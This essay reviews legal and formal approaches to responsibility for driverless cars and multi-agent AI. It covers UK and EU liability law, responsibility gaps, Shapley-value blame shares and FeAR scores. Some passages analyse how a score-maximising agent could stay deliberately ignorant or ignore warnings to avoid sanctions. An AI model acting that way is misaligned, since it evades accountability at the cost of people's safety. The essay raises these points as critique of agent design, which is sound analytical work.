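As of December 2026, most of this has yet to take effect. The government cannot authorise any car until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, and Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects to put one before Parliament in 2027. The insurers' duties don't yet apply to any car either. Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026), writing for a law firm in June, noted that the government had not listed any vehicle as automated under the 2018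 act.

One part of the 2024 Act, a permit scheme for driverless passenger services, came into force on 15 May 2026. But Uber and the British company Wayve used ordinary private hire licences when they began carrying paying passengers in London in September. Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that a licensed driver therefore sits in each car and remains legally responsible even while the software is driving.

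The EU has extended its law on defective products instead. Its revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers and certain other companies liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. Software, including AI, now counts as a product, as the law firm Covington (2025) notes. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to change their national laws, and the new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved that second date one day earlier.

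The directive also introduces rights to the disclosure of evidence and new presumptions about defects and causation, according to *The Product Liability Directive*, an overview by the law firm Linklaters. These should help people who can't work out what went wrong inside a car's software. People can still bring claims based on contract or fault under national law, according to the preamble of the directive itself, the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024).

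### Sharing the bill

Statutes like these weaken the claim that courts need automated reasoning about responsibility, at least for deciding who should compensate an injured pedestrian. Yazdanpanah and colleagues could reply that someone must still decide who ultimately bears the loss after the pedestrian is paid. The insurer may want its money back from the manufacturer, which may blame the supplier of a sensor or the company that operated the car. Under the British Act, the self-driving entity and the operator can be different companies with overlapping duties. If a sensor becomes dirty during a journey and neither the car nor the operator's staff detects it, both companies may have failed in their duties.

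They could add that product liability still requires a defect. To show that a car's driving was defective, an expert may have to work out what it could have done instead, given what it had detected. That is close to the reasoning Yazdanpanah and colleagues want to automate. Britain also plans to have independent inspectors, who will establish the causes of incidents without assigning blame, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025). Software that traces causes through logs could be useful to them even if no court accepted its findings on who was sanctionable.

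Companies can settle many of these disputes by contract, and may prefer a fixed split to an argument about causes. Contracts are less help when the red and blue cars come from manufacturers that have never dealt with each other. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility don't divide the bill in that case, because either car could have prevented the crash by stopping, so each gets degree 1. The Shapley value would give each car half if their positions were the same. Yazdanpanah and colleagues thought that such fair-share methods take too much computation to scale, but a dispute among four companies needs little, because the method compares what different groups of parties could have done and four companies form only fifteen groups.

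## The research it proposed and what later papers did with it

Yazdanpanah and colleagues propose three lines of research: agents that take their own responsibility into account, tools for cases where norms conflict, and models that learn as well as reason. Later papers have mostly addressed the first line and the question of whether anyone can guarantee that somebody will be responsible when things go wrong.

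### Agents that anticipate responsibility

A planning program normally scores each action by how well it serves the program's goals, and picks the best. Yazdanpanah and colleagues want to add a unit that estimates how responsible the agent would be if an action violated a norm, and how large the sanction would be. The program would then lower the action's score accordingly. A car would still try to arrive early, but it would not take a risk to do so if the expected sanctions outweighed the benefit of saving time.

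Yazdanpanah and colleagues expect such agents to be more prudent, either by choosing less risky actions or by trying to reduce uncertainty. The second is doubtful if ignorance is an excuse. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a pedestrian is standing behind a parked van, and that hitting one carries the companion paper's penalty of $100,000. Driving on then has an expected penalty of $10. But if the penalty applies only when the car has detected the pedestrian, a car that doesn't look has an expected penalty of zero. Looking takes time and doesn't improve the score, so a program that maximises its score won't look.

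The companion paper's strict definition removes this incentive when a cautious option exists. The car could have crept past the van, so it is blameworthy whether or not it looked. When no option is safe without more information, a car that could have obtained that information may still be responsible, which is Dastani and Yazdanpanah's point about the hidden pedestrian.

This only works if the model includes finding out among the car's possible actions. If a manufacturer leaves out a sensor, it removes that action, and ignorance excuses the car again. The manufacturer is then the obvious party to blame, but a model of cars at a junction doesn't include it. Yazdanpanah and colleagues also suggest that any agent partly aware of a danger had a chance to help avoid it and so deserves some liability. That gives a car a reason to ignore warnings, unless ignoring them carries at least as much liability.

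### Conflicting and changing norms

In the paper's main example of a norm conflict, a driverless car is taking a passenger to hospital for urgent medical attention. If it keeps to the speed limit, it may arrive too late, and if it speeds, it breaks a safety norm. The car can avoid either violation but not both, so a test based only on whether it could have avoided the violation would make it liable whatever it does. A less dramatic conflict arises when an owner tells a car to keep its plans private but other cars need to know them to avoid a collision.

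Yazdanpanah and colleagues propose software that ranks norms, using formal models of argument and methods that select norms by the values they serve. It would rank individual norms because an agent may have to choose between its owner's values, its assigned tasks and public regulations, even when a single ethical principle covers them all. They would provide several rankings based on different normative theories rather than impose one. The agent would still have to act on one ranking, and they don't say who should choose it.

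A ranking also leaves out amounts. If saving the passenger ranks above obeying the speed limit, it does so no matter how fast the car is going or how many people are crossing the road. Weights would handle this better, and the sanctions in the agent's scoring could supply them.

The third proposal deals with uncertainty. Both the agents and whoever judges them afterwards have imperfect knowledge of the agents' surroundings, their abilities and the current norms. Yazdanpanah and colleagues suggest combining norms that an agent learns by observation with built-in formal rules. A car that learns from drivers who routinely speed may conclude that speeding is acceptable and judge itself blameless for it. The built-in rules would have to prevent this, but the authors don't explain how they would interact with the learned norms.

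### Who took up the ideas

Of the later papers discussed here, *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) makes the most use of the proposals. Mu and Najib cite Yazdanpanah and colleagues for the notion of responsibility-aware agents and build a mathematical version of it. They leave norms and learning to future work.

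Other works cite the paper only in passing. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) cites it to support one sentence about why artificial agents should be able to quantify responsibility. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) lists it among works on group responsibility, and a companion article does much the same. The results in these papers still bear directly on what Yazdanpanah and colleagues hope to achieve.

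### Three meanings of "gap"

Yazdanpanah and colleagues use "gap" to mean that shares of responsibility within a responsible group are unclear, as with the poisoned canteen. Jiang and Naumov apply the term to a bad outcome for which no single agent is responsible. They count an agent as responsible if it had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. In *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), they distinguish both meanings from a third, which they trace to writers such as the philosopher Andreas Matthias. In his 2004 article on learning machines, a gap arises because nobody has enough control over what the machine does to be fairly held responsible for it.

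These meanings lead to very different conclusions about the crash between the red and blue cars. For Jiang and Naumov there is no gap, because either car could have prevented the crash by stopping. They would say the crash has the opposite problem, too many responsible agents. For Yazdanpanah and colleagues there may still be a gap, since nobody has yet worked out how much of the responsibility each car bears.

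A formula for dividing responsibility solves the problem as Yazdanpanah and colleagues define it, provided people accept the formula. It can also help with some of the gaps Jiang and Naumov describe. Jiang and Naumov's main example is a prisoner on death row who asks for clemency. In many American states, both a clemency board and the governor must support the request. If both refuse at the same time and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither could have saved him alone, but they could have together. The Shapley value, which Mu and Najib also use, would give each of them half the responsibility.

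Shares are much less help with Matthias's gap. A formula can assign a learning machine 70% of the responsibility for an accident, but that doesn't identify anyone who can fairly answer for it. Jiang and Naumov suggest that for now this responsibility should probably pass to the machine's owners and manufacturers. That may be sensible, but it is a decision about who should pay that no calculation of shares can justify.

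### Can designers rule gaps out?

Changing the order in which agents act can ensure that someone is always accountable. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, Ann, Bob and Charles are a dance team, and the rules require one woman and one man to wear costumes of the same colour. If all three choose independently from red, white and blue, nobody can guarantee a match, so nobody is responsible if they fail. If Ann chooses last and can see the men's costumes, she can always match one of them, and she alone is responsible for a failure.

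Changing the order of decisions doesn't always close the gap. In practice the clemency board decides first. The board can't guarantee that the prisoner lives, because the governor might still refuse, and if the board refuses, the governor can't overrule it. So the gap exists in this order, and it would still exist if the governor decided first.

Jiang and Naumov proved that checking for gaps is hard in general, even when each agent acts only once, in a fixed order, and knows every earlier choice. To show that a procedure has no gap, a checker must show that for *every* combination of choices that ends badly, *some* agent had an alternative that would have prevented the bad outcome for *every* choice open to the later agents. This nesting of "every", "some" and "every" places the problem in the class Π<sub>3</sub>, and it is as hard as any problem in that class. No program can solve all cases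 efficiently unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

Checking that there is never more than one responsible agent takes one layer fewer (Π<sub>2</sub>). Surprisingly, checking that there is always exactly one takes the same number of layers, although it also rules out gaps.

These results assume that a compact logical formula describes the procedure. Shi showed in 2024 that if the input is instead a tree listing every possible course of events, the time needed to find gaps grows only polynomially with the size of the tree. But the tree can be enormous. Thirty agents with two options each produce more than a billion outcomes. Four cars at a junction produce only sixteen, which a designer could easily check. The theorem is therefore an obstacle to certifying a whole city's traffic, but not to designing a single junction or an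 operating theatre with a few robots.

### Responsibility for the gap itself

In their companion article, Jiang and Naumov study a way to fill responsibility gaps without dividing responsibility. An agent has "second-order" responsibility if it could have guaranteed that there would be no gap. The clemency board meets this definition. If it had supported the prisoner, the governor could have saved him and would therefore have been responsible for any execution. Because the board refused, nobody was responsible for the prisoner's death.

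If this level leaves a gap too, one can ask who could have prevented that gap, and so on. Jiang and Naumov proved that when *n* agents each act once in order, somebody is always responsible at level *n* or below, but working out how many levels a given procedure needs gets harder with each level.

The agent responsible under this method isn't always the one most people would blame. Suppose three factories, A, B and C, decide in turn whether to dump waste in a river, and the waste from any one of them kills the fish. A holds back, then B and C both dump. B and C could have saved the fish by agreeing not to dump, so under an account of group responsibility they are responsible together. Under Jiang and Naumov's method only B is responsible, at the second level, because if B had held back, C would have been responsible for dumping. Jiang and Naumov see this as an advantage, since it avoids a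 "circle of blame". But C did the same thing as B, and isn't responsible because B's waste was already going to kill the fish.

### Backups and shared blame

Jiang and Naumov treat it as a defect when several agents are responsible for the same outcome. They call this diffusion of responsibility and warn that each agent may leave the problem to the others or blame them afterwards. Their view conflicts with Yazdanpanah and colleagues' advice to build in backups.

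Better design can't remove the conflict as long as responsibility means the power to prevent an outcome, because a backup without that power would be useless. Having the agents act in turn doesn't remove it either. Jiang and Naumov point out that an agent that could guarantee a good outcome when everyone acted at once can still do so when they take turns.

Accountability can avoid this problem because it also depends on who had which task. A designer can assign one agent to update a value and another to check the update and repair it. If both fail, each is still accountable for its own task and can't claim to have thought the other was doing it.

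### Two cars in the snow

Mu and Najib's method for dividing responsibility also covers cases where actions can fail. In their example, two driverless cars approach a junction in the snow and will crash unless at least one of them stops. Car A has an 80% chance of stopping if it brakes, and car B has a 40% chance. Neither car brakes, so they crash.

Mu and Najib calculate how likely a crash would have been if some of the cars had behaved as they did while the others did their best to avoid it:

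| Cars that behave as they did | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1 |
| A only | 0.6 |
| B only | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.12 |

A car's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to this chance over every order in which the cars can be added. If A comes first, it raises the chance from 0.12 to 0.6, an increase of 0.48. If it comes after B, it raises the chance from 0.2 to 1, an increase of 0.8. The average is 0.64, which is A's degree of responsibility. B adds 0.08 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes after A, so its degree is 0.24. The two degrees add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the risk that would have existed even if both cars had braked, and the method assigns it to neither car. If a court divided the whole bill in the same proportions, A would pay about 73% and B about 27%.

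A's share is larger because A had the better chance of stopping. That is reasonable if snow caused the difference, but less so if B's owner fitted worn tyres. If A's tyres had been as bad as B's, A's degree would have fallen from 0.64 to 0.32 and B's would have risen to 0.32. An owner could therefore halve a car's responsibility by neglecting its tyres. To avoid rewarding that neglect, the model has to include the owner's earlier decision, as with the missing sensor.

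Mu and Najib prove that the degrees always add up to the avoidable part of the risk, that agents who contribute equally get equal degrees, and that an agent who contributes nothing gets zero. They also claim that an agent's degree never falls when one describes an avoidable outcome more broadly, but one of their own examples can be used to show that this is wrong. A car that turns left at a T-junction will certainly be late, and one that turns right has a 20% chance of being late. The car that turns left has a degree of responsibility of 0.8 for being late, but a degree of 1 for the narrower outcome of being late by the left-hand road, which it could have avoided completely. So lawyers could still change the result by describing the harm differently, much as they could with the poisoned canteen.

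### Trading reward against responsibility

Mu and Najib then give each agent a score equal to its expected reward minus a fixed weight times its degree of responsibility. This is close to what Yazdanpanah and colleagues proposed, but with one weight instead of sanctions for particular norms. Mu and Najib look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. They show that, when the goal is to reach or avoid certain states, a computer can find an equilibrium using an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, though it may still take a very long time.

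They calculate an equilibrium for the snowy junction in which A brakes 42% of the time and B 62.5%. These figures are unreliable because the formulas behind them give both cars zero responsibility when neither brakes, which contradicts the 0.64 and 0.24 calculated earlier.

Their earlier figures allow a comparison with the simpler design, in which a car is only penalized for crashing. Suppose the weight on responsibility and the crash penalty are both 10. If B is going to brake, both designs make braking worth 4.8 to A. If B isn't going to brake, the crash penalty makes braking worth 8 to A, because it lowers the chance of a crash from 1 to 0.2. The responsibility penalty makes it worth only 6.4, because B would have shared responsibility for the crash. Sharing responsibility therefore weakens A's incentive to brake when B is being reckless, which is when A's braking does the most to prevent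 a crash. A designer could raise the weight to compensate, but a fair way of dividing blame after a crash isn't automatically a good guide to how cars should drive.

### Responsibility for getting in the way

George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues instead measure how far one agent's movement reduces the safe options of another, whether or not anything bad happens. For each agent, they calculate which accelerations would avoid a collision over a short period. They then compare this set with the set the agent would have had if the other agent had made its expected move, such as carrying on at the same speed. The score is the proportion of safe options that the other agent removed, and it is negative if the other agent added options.

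In one example, a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and the pedestrian slows down. The robot removes 30% of the pedestrian's safe options and scores 0.3. The pedestrian gives the robot about 10% more safe options and scores −0.1. Speeding up can be better than slowing down when two paths cross. An agent that accelerates out of the way can score −0.2, while one that slows down and blocks the crossing scores 0.1.

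The score depends heavily on which move is expected. If people walking towards each other normally hold their course, stepping aside is courteous. But if the custom is for everyone to move left, an agent that steps right takes away options the other was entitled to expect. George and colleagues therefore need an agreed set of norms before they can measure anything, which makes Yazdanpanah and colleagues' second research theme more urgent.

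They also tried using the scores to choose an agent's next move in a crowd of eight. The best move varied greatly depending on whether the agent minimised its average effect on the others or its effect on the worst-affected one. The calculation is currently too slow for real-time driving.

The measure fails when two agents block a third in the same way. If two agents accelerate from opposite sides towards a third standing between them, the third has no safe option left, yet each of the two scores zero because the other would have hit it anyway. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by scoring groups as well as individuals. In its simulation of a robot crossing the paths of seven pedestrians, the individual scores show the robot restricting only three of them. The group scores show that it also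 restricts the other four, in combination with another pedestrian. The method then ranks agents by influence, but the ranking doesn't determine how to divide costs among them.

This approach is attractive for the crash-log software that Yazdanpanah and colleagues wanted because it needs little more than recorded movements and an agreed set of expected moves. It ignores what anyone knew or intended, so it can't establish blame or liability. George and colleagues suggest a more limited use, in which software could search large sets of traffic data for high scores and pass those cases to human experts or other programs to assess knowledge, motives and the law.
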